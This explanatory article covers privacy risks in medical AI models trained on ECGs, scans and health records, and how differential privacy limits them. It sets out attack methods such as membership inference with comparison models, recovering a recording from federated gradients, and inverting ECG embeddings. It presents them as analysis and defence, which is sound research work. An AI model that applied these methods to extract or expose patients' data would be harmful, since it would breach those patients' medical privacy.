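Suppose the hospital adds the ECG of the patient with palpitations to its training data and fine-tunes its arrhythmia model. The finished model contains only weights, and nobody can read the ECG from them. But someone who already has a copy of the ECG may be able to tell that the hospital trained on it. This attack may do little better than guessing for most patients, but it almost always succeeds for some.

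If a hospital trained a model only on patients of a heart failure clinic, anyone who learns that a person's ECG was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. Knowing that the ECG was included is fairly harmless if the data covered the general population.

### Why networks remember single patients

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the error on each record in the training set. Most of the adjustment captures patterns that many patients share, but some of it fits the peculiarities of one record, so the model becomes slightly more confident about that record than it would otherwise be. This happens even in a model that is not overfitted, meaning one that does about as well on new data as on its training data. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models* describes evidence that language models memorise rare and unique sequences far more than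 common ones.

A patient with a common diagnosis may still be exposed if their image looks unusual. In *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues fine-tuned medical image models with and without particular images and compared the error on each image. Every combination of model and dataset showed memorisation, but the rarest class was not the most memorised. In a dataset with equally common classes, a controlled change to the grey levels of some images raised their memorisation score from 0.004 to 0.480.

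Physiological signals make the problem worse because one patient supplies many similar examples. If a developer cuts a 24-hour ECG into ten-second windows that start every five seconds, the network gets about 17,000 examples from the same patient. The shape of a heartbeat also differs between people and stays fairly stable over time. *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* (Wang, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2026) cites several systems that recognise people from their ECGs. Deleting one of a patient's recordings from the training data may therefore do little to protect that patient's privacy if the others remain.

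### Four kinds of attack

People often use "re-identification" for any privacy failure, but the attacks differ in what they require and in whom they threaten:

| Attack | What the attacker starts with | What the attacker learns | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | A patient's recording and access to the model | Whether the developer trained on it | Training patients |
| Attribute inference | A recording or its embedding | A fact such as sex or a diagnosis | Anyone |
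| Re-identification | An unnamed recording or embedding, and a named one to match it with | Whose it is | Anyone |
| Reconstruction | The model's weights, or an embedding | An approximate copy of the recording | Training patients (from weights) or anyone (from an embedding) |

A privacy guarantee for training can only help with leaks that come from the training.

### How membership inference works

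The attacker compares the hospital's model with models trained on similar patients but not on the ECG being tested. Suppose the hospital's model gives this ECG a 0.97 probability of atrial fibrillation, while the comparison models typically give 0.90. On the log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0 and 1, these are 3.5 and 2.2. If the comparison models' log-odds values are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.4, fewer than one in a thousand of these models would give a value that high. The attacker concludes that the hospital probably trained on this ECG.

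The comparison matters because some ECGs are easy to classify. If every model gives an ECG a confidence of 0.97, the hospital model's high confidence is not evidence that the ECG was in its training data.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of such attacks because it can hide a small number of patients who have no protection at all. Suppose an attack is tested on 1,000 training patients and 1,000 others. If it recognises 20 of the training patients with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, its accuracy is 50.5% and its AUC is 0.51, both barely better than chance.

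A better measure is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, meaning the share of training patients an attack identifies while wrongly flagging very few others. Suppose thieves steal the ECGs of 100,000 patients from a regional archive, and a hospital trained its model on 1,000 of those patients. An attack that identifies 60% of the training patients and wrongly flags 40% of the rest flags 40,200 people, and only 1.5% of them were in the training data. An attack that identifies only 20%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, flags 299 people, and two-thirds of them were. If the second attack's false-positive rate were 1%, only 17% of the patients it flagged would be training patients, so even that common threshold is lenient when training patients are a small minority.

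### Patients hidden by the average

Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured the risk patient by patient in *Disparate Privacy Risks From Medical AI*, published in *Nature* in June 2026. They studied diagnostic models for seven clinical datasets, which included medical images, ECGs and health records. One dataset contained 21,799 ECGs and another 377,110 chest X-rays, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

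A single trained model allows only one guess about each patient, which is either right or wrong. Estimating a particular patient's exposure takes many models, some trained with that patient's data and some without. Training them takes a lot of computation, which may be one reason earlier studies reported averages.

Knolle and colleagues found that attacks succeeded almost perfectly against individual patients even where the average over all records was close to random guessing. The number of patients at high risk rose substantially with model capacity. Groups scarce in the training data had disproportionately high risk, whether the researchers divided patients by disease, self-reported race, insurance, sex or imaging protocol. Knolle told Physics World that patients from under-represented minorities tended to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk.

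These results undermine any privacy claim based on an average. They also add to the case for small models, which are easier to verify. They don't establish how exposed the patients in a large encoder's pretraining data are. More capacity should make memorisation easier, but each patient is also a smaller part of a dataset of millions. The results probably apply most closely to a hospital that fine-tunes a large model on its own modest collection.

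The attack is demanding. In *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), published by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), Georg Kaissis, one of the senior authors, says an attacker needs access to the model, a copy of the patient's record, and the computers and similar data to build comparison models. Someone with the record already knows a good deal about the patient. The attack adds that the patient was in the training set, and how much this reveals depends on which patients the set includes. In an article for Imperial College London, Ruth Ntumba quotes Ben Glocker, another author, on a model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether cancer immunotherapy will work. The blood test alone doesn't show that someone has cancer, but membership in that training set could.

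### The audit of ECG encoders

Wang and colleagues ran what they call the first systematic study of membership inference on ECG foundation encoders. They pretrained four encoders of their own on each of five public datasets. Two encoders used contrastive learning, and two used masked reconstruction. The attacker had one of three levels of access:

- a single score for each window, such as the reconstruction error
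- the same scores collected over many windows, with a small network trained to combine them
- the embeddings themselves, which the attacker compared with those of known training patients

They set each attack's threshold to aim for a 1% false-positive rate. The table gives the share of training patients caught for one encoder of each type:

| Dataset | Contrastive: score | Contrastive: combined scores | Contrastive: embeddings | Masked: score | Masked: combined scores | Masked: embeddings |
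|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (wearable recordings) | 80% | 83% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 57% |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 25% | 33% | 100% | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| LTDB (long-term monitoring) | 25% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| MIT-BIH (arrhythmias) | 22% | 30% | 35% | 6% | 21% | 17% |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | 14% | 23% | 26% | 0% | 22% | 15% |

Leakage was highest in small cohorts and much lower in SHAREE, the largest dataset, with 2.3 million windows. Leakage through embeddings was highest for the contrastive encoders, while the masked encoder often leaked more through its reconstruction error. A service that hides its embeddings can therefore still leak information if it returns a score.

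However, the people who were not in the training data came from other datasets. The recordings differ in device and original sampling rate, from 128 to 1,000 readings a second, and converting them all to 250 doesn't remove all the differences. For example, a recording made at 128 readings a second can't contain frequencies above 64 Hz. An attack could score 100% by recognising which dataset a recording came from, without detecting anything specific to the individual. This is especially likely for the embedding attack, since even an encoder trained on neither group might place recordings from the same device close together.

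Wang and colleagues acknowledge the confounding and argue that linking a recording to a contributing institution is a privacy risk in itself. That is fair, but the attack might just as easily flag a patient of the same institution who never took part. Testing participation would require holding back some patients from each dataset as the comparison group.

The small test groups are another reason for caution. Embedding results for the smallest datasets are simple fractions such as 4/7 and 2/3, which suggests that the groups contained about seven and three training patients. If there were also seven outsiders, a true false-positive rate as high as 35% could still produce no false alarms among them. The audit is a good reason to test ECG encoders properly, but it doesn't show how much a model like ECGFounder leaks about its training patients.

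### Memorisation in health records

Models that generate text or medical codes can leak patient data by reproducing their training records. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) built six tests for this in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* and applied them to EHRMamba2, a model that continues a patient's sequence of diagnoses, drugs and laboratory codes. They trained it on MIMIC-IV, a public collection of US hospital records, so they knew which patients' records the training data included.

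Given only a patient's demographics, the model predicted sensitive diagnoses (infectious diseases, substance abuse and mental health conditions) at close to chance level. When it was given the first 50 codes of the record, excluding those that revealed the diagnosis, the AUC rose to between 0.72 and 0.75. The researchers flagged a patient when more than 30% of the generated continuations contained the diagnosis. For mental health conditions, this flagged 202 patients, 72% of them correctly, and identified 11% of all patients who had such a condition.

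The improvement doesn't prove memorisation, because a doctor who reads more of a record also guesses better. One prompt described little more than a 48-year-old with a history of falls, and 31% of the continuations included alcohol abuse, which could be memory or a reasonable statistical guess. Tonekaboni and colleagues tried to separate the two by changing the patient's age and checking whether the prediction disappeared. But the rate of alcohol abuse varies with age, so a statistical guess could disappear too. Running the same prompts on similar patients outside the training data would be a cleaner test.

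Two of the other results look reassuring, but neither rules out leakage. Classifiers trained on the embeddings did no better than chance at finding sensitive diagnoses, and a membership attack on 10,000 samples found no significant difference between training patients and others. The classifiers may have missed information, because the model's own continuations predicted these diagnoses fairly well from the same number of codes. The membership attack used no comparison models and measured the overall distribution of scores. Knolle and colleagues showed that some patients can face near-certain exposure even when the overall result is reassuring.

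### Can an attacker rebuild the recordings?

*Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* (ICML 2026) tested an attack that uses only a fine-tuned model's weights. The attack estimates the embeddings of the training images from the weights, then reconstructs the images from those embeddings. The study covered sixteen foundation models, twelve of them medical, and seven datasets of X-rays, pathology slides and eye images.

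The attack recovered embeddings with varying success, and most easily for X-rays, but never produced a recognisable image. The study rates the current risk as low. It also found that training only a linear classifier on a frozen encoder stopped the complete attack every time, and calls this defence "future-proof". That seems too strong for a result about existing attacks, although such a classifier has little capacity to store images. The defence also has a drawback, because Cong, Liu and Wu found that linear classifiers on frozen public encoders were the easiest to mislead with altered EEGs. It also does not protect patients whose data were used to train the encoder originally.

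Rebuilding a recording from its own embedding is much easier. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) attacked ECGFounder and three other ECG models in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*. They collected a limited number of ECGs, paired each with the embedding a model returned, and trained a network to imitate that model. They then used the imitation to generate enough extra pairs to train a second network, which turns embeddings back into ECGs. In the best case, with 1,000 pairs from the ST-MEM model, disease classifiers achieved 99.6% of their original AUC on the rebuilt ECGs. The rebuilt recordings were new ones sent to the model, not its training data.

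### Why common safeguards are not guarantees

Removing names and record numbers does not change the waveform. If the shape of a heartbeat identifies a person, anyone with a named recording, perhaps from a smartwatch, can look for a match. *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care* describes de-identification as a data-handling step with no formal guarantee. A model trained on records without names can still memorise them.

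Releasing embeddings instead of recordings has the same weakness. Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, took the embedding of one brain scan and looked for the most similar embedding among all the other scans in the dataset. They counted how often it belonged to the same person:

| Encoder | OASIS-2 (150 people) | MIRIAD (69 people) |
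|---|---|---|
| AnatCL | 92.1% | 99.4% |
| DINO-ViT, trained on ordinary photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% |
| SAM-Med3D, trained to outline organs | 13.9% | 77.5% |
| Random guess | 0.7% | 1.5% |

None of the developers had trained these encoders to recognise people. The researchers also predicted each person's recorded sex from the embeddings, with a balanced accuracy of up to 95.5%. AnatCL was the easiest encoder for matching but the worst for predicting sex, so a hospital that tests for one kind of leak can't assume the other is similar.

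However, matching among 69 people is far easier than among a whole country. In *Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026) tried to match chest X-rays with their written reports. The best model picked the right report 15.4% of the time among 100 candidates, but only 0.15% of the time among 43,793. An attacker with that success rate would almost always be wrong, although it is still about 66 times better than chance.

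Test sets can also exaggerate the risk. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) quotes a re-identification rate of up to 94% for retinal images, from a 2025 study. *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval* (2026) recounts a published response, which argued that near-duplicate images in the test set could explain the result. The brain scan results are more convincing because the scans came from separate visits.

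In federated learning, hospitals keep their recordings and send only weight updates to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. But the updates depend on the recordings, sometimes in a very simple way. Suppose the first layer computes z = Wx + b from a recording x, and L is the training error. For unit i,

∂L/∂Wᵢ = (∂L/∂zᵢ) · x and ∂L/∂bᵢ = ∂L/∂zᵢ.

If a hospital sends these gradients for a single recording, the server can divide the first by the second and get x exactly, as long as the second isn't zero. Averaging the gradients over many recordings mixes the recordings together, but a malicious server can get around this by designing the initial weights so that few recordings activate each unit. Researchers have used a specially crafted model to recover medical images and text from hospitals' updates.

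Encrypting the updates so that the server sees only their sum would make this harder, but membership inference still works on the finished model as it does on any other trained model.

### How likely is an attack in practice?

Some researchers think these studies overstate the danger. In a March 2026 commentary reported in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, Rui Santos and colleagues argue that linking model outputs to a person is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". They also point out that predicting someone's age or sex falls far short of identifying them. They still want technical safeguards and standard privacy audits.

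The historical record partly supports them. For *Global healthcare fairness*, Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022) searched more than 10,000 US news sources for stories about re-identification between 2016 and 2021. Of the 186 stories they found, 23 discussed an actual case, and none of those involved health data. Meanwhile, hackers were stealing identifiable records directly from hospital servers. Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) take leakage from models seriously in *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, but they agree that ordinary breaches are often the simpler route to patient data. Seastedt and colleagues also warn that restricting data would slow medical research and leave poorer countries even less represented in it.

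But membership inference attacks are less likely than file thefts to make the news, so the absence of stories is weaker evidence that they aren't happening. An insurer that bought a risk profile based on such an attack would have no reason to tell the patient. Breaches also supply the auxiliary data the attack needs, so every stolen archive makes more patients vulnerable to it.

A model can also reveal patient information when nobody is trying to extract it. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe a hypothetical note-writing assistant, fine-tuned on records that still contain names, which completes a doctor's sentence with another patient's name and telephone number. An ECG classifier can't do this because it returns only scores.

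The sceptics are probably right that few attackers would bother today with a broad encoder trained on more than a million people. They are less convincing about a model fine-tuned on a few hundred patients from one clinic, where each patient has more influence on the weights and learning that someone was in the training data amounts to learning their diagnosis. A hospital that publishes those weights also can't recall them when a better attack appears or when someone steals the matching records.

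## How does differential privacy limit what a model reveals?

Differential privacy (DP) limits each patient's influence on a model by adding randomness to training. The limit applies to every patient, including unusual patients whom attackers can almost always identify in models trained without DP. It also holds against every attack on the model.

### The definition

Two datasets are neighbours if one is the other plus a single record. A training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ and every set O of possible models,

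P(M(D) is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in O) + δ.

For the patient with palpitations, let O be the set of models that give the patient's ECG at least a 0.97 probability of atrial fibrillation. Suppose training without this ECG produces such a model 1% of the time. If ε is 1 and δ is negligible, training with it produces one at most 2.72% of the time. The inequality also holds with D and D′ swapped, so including the ECG can't make any outcome much less likely either.

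The δ term allows for rare failures and must be very small. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability δ, and nothing else, would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With n patients and δ = 1/n, it would publish one record on average. *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2025), a review of 74 studies, reports that researchers often set δ at about 1/n. A smaller value is safer, although the usual training method doesn't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

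DP also holds under post-processing, meaning that any further computation on the output keeps the same guarantee as long as it doesn't use the protected data again (*Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, 2026). A hospital can therefore publish the weights, compress them or fine-tune them on other patients' data without weakening the original guarantee. The guarantee also holds if an attacker combines the weights with any stolen records.

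### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training repeatedly takes a batch of records and computes a gradient, which gives the change to each weight that would reduce the error fastest. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) limits each record's effect on that gradient and then adds noise. One step works like this:

1. Put each of the N records in the batch independently with probability q, so that the batch contains about B = qN records.
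2. Compute a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/|g|).
4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the sum.
6. Divide by B and update the weights.

Suppose the clipping limit C and the noise scale σ are both 1, and three ECGs produce the gradients (0.3, 0.4), (3, 4) and (−0.6, 0) in a model with two weights. Only (3, 4) is longer than 1, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The sum is then (0.3, 1.2), and noise of, say, (0.8, −0.5) turns it into (1.1, 0.7). The ECG with the long gradient may be an unusual one that the model got badly wrong, and it would have dominated the update without clipping. Because of clipping, removing any one ECG changes the sum by at most 1, and noise of a similar size hides the difference.

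Randomised smoothing uses the same mathematics as DP-SGD, but its noise hides a small change to a recording, whereas the noise in DP-SGD hides whether a record contributed to the sum of gradients.

### What the accountant adds up

Each step reveals a little more, and a program called a privacy accountant calculates the total. Adding up the ε of every step gives a valid total, but usually one that is far too high. The noise in each step is independent, so misleading evidence from one step partly cancels real evidence from another. Modern accountants capture this cancellation by tracking the full distribution of the evidence.

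For DP-SGD, a single number, μ, usually summarises the result well. It means that detecting a record is at least as hard as telling whether one random draw came from a normal distribution centred on 0 or on μ, both with standard deviation 1. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), which introduced this measure, considers values up to 0.5 reasonably private and says that a μ of 6 or more promises almost nothing. When σ is well above 1, a good approximation after T steps is

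μ ≈ (B/N) × √T / σ.

*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) analyses an image classifier trained for 2,000 steps with σ = 9.4 and about 16,400 of its 50,000 images in each batch. The approximation gives μ = 1.56, and the paper's accountant gives 1.57. A certificate needs the accountant's figure, because approximations of this kind can understate the privacy loss.

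The formula shows why large datasets help. Doubling N halves μ, because each record is half as likely to enter any given batch. The developer can instead keep μ the same and halve the noise.

A larger batch size B reduces the noise in the average gradient, but it also makes the batch more likely to include any given record, so σ has to rise. In the approximation, these two effects cancel, and the noise is C√T/(Nμ) whatever the batch size. Large batches still help if the network can learn in fewer steps. They also let developers avoid a σ below about 1, where the approximation breaks down and the privacy loss rises steeply.

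The privacy accountant's calculation doesn't depend on the contents of the ECGs or the size of the network. An encoder with two billion parameters can therefore have exactly the same guarantee as a small classifier, which is a major difference from robustness verification. The guarantee doesn't cover whether such a model is still accurate.

The total is right only if the training followed the assumptions behind it. For example, Gomez and colleagues' analysis requires the random sampling in step 1, but many training programs instead shuffle the records and work through them in order.

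The total privacy loss must also include everything that influenced the released model. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained chest X-ray classifiers with a budget of ε = 1 and kept the version that performed best on validation images. They report the ε spent up to that version, which was as low as 0.2. But they chose it by comparing it with later versions, so the choice depends on the whole run and the safe figure is the full budget of 1.

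### From a budget to a limit on attackers

To turn the budget into a limit on membership inference, let O be the set of models that lead an attacker to say "this record was in the training data". The probability of O is the attack's true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was there and its false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so

TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the definition to the opposite answer gives a companion inequality:

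TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ).

*Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal, 2025) gives both limits in an equivalent form. Both always hold, so the lower limit is the binding one.

With a negligible δ and an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 1 allows a TPR of at most 0.27%. At ε = 8, the first formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing, and the companion formula gives 99.97%. By these two limits alone, ε = 8 offers almost no protection.

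However, DP-SGD satisfies many pairs of ε and δ at once, and together they form a curve that usually gives a much tighter limit. Take a run with ε = 8 at δ = 0.00001 whose curve matches the Gaussian one. The same run also satisfies ε = 4 at δ = 0.026. Putting that pair into the first formula gives 5.5% + 2.6%, or about 8%. Using the whole curve, which for a given μ means TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ), brings the limit down slightly further:

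| ε at δ = 0.00001 | μ | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from this pair alone | Highest TPR at 0.1% FPR, from the full curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| 8 | 1.67 | 99.97% | 7.8% |
| 10 | 2.00 | 99.995% | 13.8% |

The values of μ come from Gomez and colleagues. Their image classifier shows the same gap. At an FPR of 10%, the single pair allows a TPR of up to 99.95%, while the full curve allows up to 61%.

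In the earlier example of the stolen archive, 1,000 of the 100,000 patients were in the training data. An attack with an FPR of 0.1% wrongly flags 99 of the other 99,000 patients. If each patient contributed one record and μ is 1.67, the attack can correctly identify at most 78 training patients on average, so most of the people it flags were not in the training data. With ε = 1, it can correctly identify at most two or three.

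The same curve limits other attacks on the training data, including attempts to reconstruct a record. If an attacker has a 1% chance of guessing some fact about a record without the model, a μ of 1 limits that chance to 9.2% with the model, according to Gomez and colleagues.

A hospital that only knows a vendor's ε and δ can't safely look up μ in the table, because some procedures satisfy a given ε and δ but no finite μ. The hospital needs μ itself, or the batch size, noise and number of steps. Values of ε also can't be compared directly when their δ values differ. In Gomez and colleagues' conversions, ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is slightly more private than ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

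### A patient with ten ECGs

The guarantee described so far covers one record, such as a single ECG. The US standards agency, NIST, calls this *event-level privacy*. But patients care about the privacy of everything they contributed, and many contribute more than one recording. The Harvard-Emory ECG Database, for example, includes 10.5 million ECGs from 1.8 million patients at one of its hospitals, an average of almost six each.

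If a procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-DP for one record, the general rule for k records multiplies ε by k and δ by (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). The guarantee for a patient with ten ECGs could therefore have an ε of 10 when the published figure is 1. Its δ would grow even more, almost 13,000-fold, from 0.00001 to 0.13.

Using μ avoids the huge δ, but the loss of privacy is still large. For a group of ten records, μ grows at most tenfold, from 0.27 to 2.7, and the highest TPR an attack can reach at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 0.24% to 35%. If the developer cut a 24-hour ECG into 17,000 windows and counted each one as a record, the guarantee for the patient would be meaningless.

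Papers on medical models often report differential privacy for each training example, which is weaker than privacy for each patient. *PrivMedChat* (2026), for example, trains a medical dialogue model with example-level privacy and leaves patient-level accounting as an extension.

*Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) shows why memorisation matters even without an attacker. When patients returned with a new condition, ordinary models missed it more often if they had trained on those patients' earlier records, which showed no sign of it. The increase in missed diagnoses was modest, but the influence of old ECGs could last for more than 25 years.

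They then repeated the test with DP on two large ECG collections. Even at ε = 1, predictions for a substantial share of later ECGs still changed significantly under record-level DP. With patient-level DP, at most two later ECGs were affected in the smaller collection at any ε from 1 to 1,000, and none in the larger one.

The proof can't explain all of that success, since ε = 1,000 provides essentially no guarantee. The patient-level models also trained on only one ECG per patient, which gave them less chance to learn each person's distinctive features. At ε = 1,000, signs of memorisation still appeared in 74,070 of the training ECGs in the smaller collection, so a membership inference attack might have worked on them.

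### Three ways to protect whole patients

The simplest method is to keep one record per patient, so that a record-level guarantee is also a patient-level one. Knolle and colleagues kept only each patient's most recent training ECG, which reduced one collection from 475,512 ECGs to 146,332 and the other from 6.1 million to 1.8 million. Discarding about 70% of the data is a major drawback, especially for conditions that come and go.

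A developer can cap the number of records per patient at k and calculate the privacy guarantee for a group of k records. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) explains that, in simple Gaussian releases, a person with k records can have up to k times as much influence, so the release needs k times as much noise to give the same guarantee. For DP-SGD, *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling via Mixture of Gaussians* (Ganesh, 2024) calculates the guarantee for the whole group directly, which gives a tighter result than the general group-privacy rule.

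The best cap on how much data each person contributes depends on the privacy budget, ε. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned a small language model on the emails of many senders. Of the caps they tried, five emails per sender worked best at ε = 1 and ten at ε = 8.

The third option is to clip each patient's total contribution. At each step the program samples patients instead of records, averages the gradients from several of each sampled patient's recordings, and clips that average to a maximum length of C. Suppose a patient has ten ECGs, each with a gradient of length 1 pointing in the same direction. With C = 1, the patient could move the gradient sum by 10 under record-level clipping if all ten ECGs were in the batch, but by only 1 under patient-level clipping.

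The accountant then works as before, but uses the number of patients instead of the number of records. This seems the best fit for physiological signals, because the developer can draw different windows from a long recording at each step without weakening the guarantee. But there are fewer patients than records, so training needs more noise than it would if the accountant used the number of records.

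### Duplicates, relatives and shared recordings

Patient-level DP requires the hospital to know which records belong to the same person. If a patient has two record numbers, perhaps after a hospital merger, the program treats the patient as two people and their true ε can double. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about a person with two online accounts. Duplicates are harder to find once names are removed, so the hospital should link each patient's records before removing names for training.

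Knolle and colleagues warn that family resemblance can weaken differential privacy's protection. The DP inequality still holds, since it doesn't assume that patients are independent, but it only limits what one person's data adds. Suppose five members of a family have an inherited heart rhythm disorder and all of their ECGs are in the training data. What the model reveals about the disorder in that family could depend on all five people's data, so a guarantee for one person understates the risk to the family. The hospital could apply the guarantee to the family as a single unit if it knows who is related.

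Some recordings contain data about more than one person, as a fetal heart recording does about mother and child. In *It's My Data Too*, Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues (2025) handle such cases by choosing a subset of the data in which each person appears in only a limited number of examples.

### What the guarantee leaves out

DP doesn't hide facts that hold for the population, such as a link between a certain pulse shape and heart failure. According to *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), DP guarantees that any harm resulting from the analysis could have happened even if the person had not contributed their data. NIST, the US standards agency, replaced this draft with a final version in March 2025.

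Nor does DP protect the recording that a patient submits for analysis, which needs encryption or secure hardware instead.

The original training data is still at risk. Near and Darais warn that a breach of the raw data completely nullifies the guarantee. The hospital also undermines the guarantee, on a smaller scale, if it uses some patients' ECGs outside the private training, for example to calibrate a conformal predictor. The published threshold depends on those patients' ECGs, and the training privacy budget doesn't cover that use.

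### Pretraining, fine-tuning or both

A foundation model goes through at least two rounds of training, usually on different patients. The guarantee covers only the rounds that used DP:

| Where developers used DP | Patients in the pretraining data | Patients in the hospital's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | Protected | Not protected |
| Fine-tuning only | Not protected | Protected |
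| Both | Protected | Protected |

If a vendor pretrains an encoder with differential privacy (DP), the guarantee for patients in the pretraining data still holds when hospitals later fine-tune the encoder without DP, because post-processing preserves it. If the vendor pretrains without DP, private fine-tuning can't give those patients the same guarantee, because it can't remove what the encoder has already memorised.

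Most private fine-tuning treats the pretraining data as public. That may be reasonable for an encoder trained on ordinary photographs, but Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues argue that it is hard to defend when the data came from patients. They also pretrained a chest X-ray encoder on 153,255 images with differential privacy (ε = 7.93, δ = 0.000006), with some loss of accuracy. The guarantee applies to single images, so for a patient with three images, ε could be almost 24.

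When a patient's data is used in both pretraining and fine-tuning, the patient's overall privacy guarantee must combine both budgets. If the patient contributed one image to an encoder pretrained with ε = 7.93 and another to fine-tuning with ε = 1, simple addition gives a combined ε of 8.93. If the vendor pretrained without DP, the patient has no overall guarantee, however small the fine-tuning budget is.

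Privacy loss also accumulates over repeated fine-tuning. Suppose a hospital starts from the same encoder every year, fine-tunes it on the same patients with ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, and publishes each version. Adding the ε values gives a total of up to 5 after five years. If each run has a μ of 0.27, the combined μ is 0.27 × √5, or about 0.60, which corresponds to an ε of roughly 2.5 at the original δ.

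## How much accuracy does differential privacy cost in medical models?

The accuracy lost to differential privacy depends heavily on the model's starting weights. At ε = 1, chest X-ray classifiers lost 5 points of AUROC (50 is guessing and 100 is perfect) when they started from an encoder pretrained on chest X-rays, and 18 points when they started from one pretrained on photographs. There is less evidence on body signals, and nobody appears to have pretrained an ECG, EEG or PPG foundation model with differential privacy.

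### How old ECGs affect later diagnoses

Suppose the patient with palpitations had three normal ECGs in earlier years, and the hospital trained its model on them. The new ECG resembles the old ones, so the model may give it a lower probability of atrial fibrillation than a model trained without them would. Knolle and colleagues call this memorisation bias.

To measure how including a patient in training affects predictions for that patient, the researchers split each patient's records by date, trained on the earlier ones and tested on the later ones. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the predictions of the 100 models trained on the earlier records with those of the 100 that were not. When they grouped the models at random instead, no record showed a significant difference.

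The experiments used two ECG collections. The first was MIMIC-ECG, with about 800,000 recordings from 161,000 patients. The second was part of the Harvard-Emory ECG Database (HEEDB), which supplied a pool of more than 6 million earlier ECGs for training. The experiments also included chest X-rays and emergency department records.

Most predicted probabilities changed only slightly, but in extreme cases they moved by more than 70 percentage points. Models that had trained on a patient's old records missed more new conditions, and they looked more accurate than they were when the patient's health was unchanged. A hospital that tests its model on returning patients could therefore overestimate the model's accuracy, since many of them return with the same conditions.

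Knolle and colleagues compared diagnostic accuracy only on later records whose predictions had changed significantly, and the way they split the records produced extra new conditions. The results therefore show the direction of the effect but not how many diagnoses a hospital would miss. But hospitals often use models on the patients who supplied the training data. Germany's breast screening programme, for example, uses a model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens.

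### What privacy cost the ECG models

To see how far DP reduces this bias, Knolle and colleagues trained 200 private models for each combination of dataset, privacy unit and budget, with ε set to 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. They lacked the computing power to train that many models with their original network, so they shrank it from 14 million parameters to 1.9 million.

As described in the previous section, record-level DP left significant effects even at ε = 1, while patient-level DP removed nearly all the effects on later ECGs. With record-level DP at the largest privacy budgets, some later predictions changed by more than 40 percentage points.

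Accuracy on new patients fell as the privacy budget tightened, but the study shows this decline only in a plot and doesn't give the AUROC at each budget. The 14-million-parameter models without DP scored 93.5 on MIMIC-ECG and 95.4 on HEEDB.

Part of the gap between those scores and the private ones comes from using a smaller network rather than from patient-level privacy. The researchers also tuned the training settings at ε = 100 and used them for every privacy budget, so the settings may be poorly suited to ε = 1.

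Keeping only one ECG per patient probably causes the largest avoidable loss of accuracy. Clipping each patient's total contribution instead would have let the network train on all 6.1 million HEEDB recordings, with the same noise for the same ε.

Repeating the experiment this way should be feasible, because the private runs took about 8,200 GPU-hours for 3,200 models, or less than three GPU-hours per model.

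### A private heartbeat classifier

In *Differentially Private ECG Heartbeat Classification*, Santos, Brito and Machado trained a small network to distinguish normal heartbeats from those of people who had had a heart attack. At ε = 5, the network reached 90% accuracy and an F1 score of 0.88 on a dataset of 14,552 heartbeats.

However, the guarantee covers a single heartbeat. A ten-second ECG usually contains ten or more, so by the general rule for groups, the ε for a patient who contributed one such recording could be 50 or more. The researchers also don't say whether they kept each patient's heartbeats together when they split the data 70/15/15. If heartbeats from the same patient ended up in both the training and test sets, the reported accuracy is probably too high.

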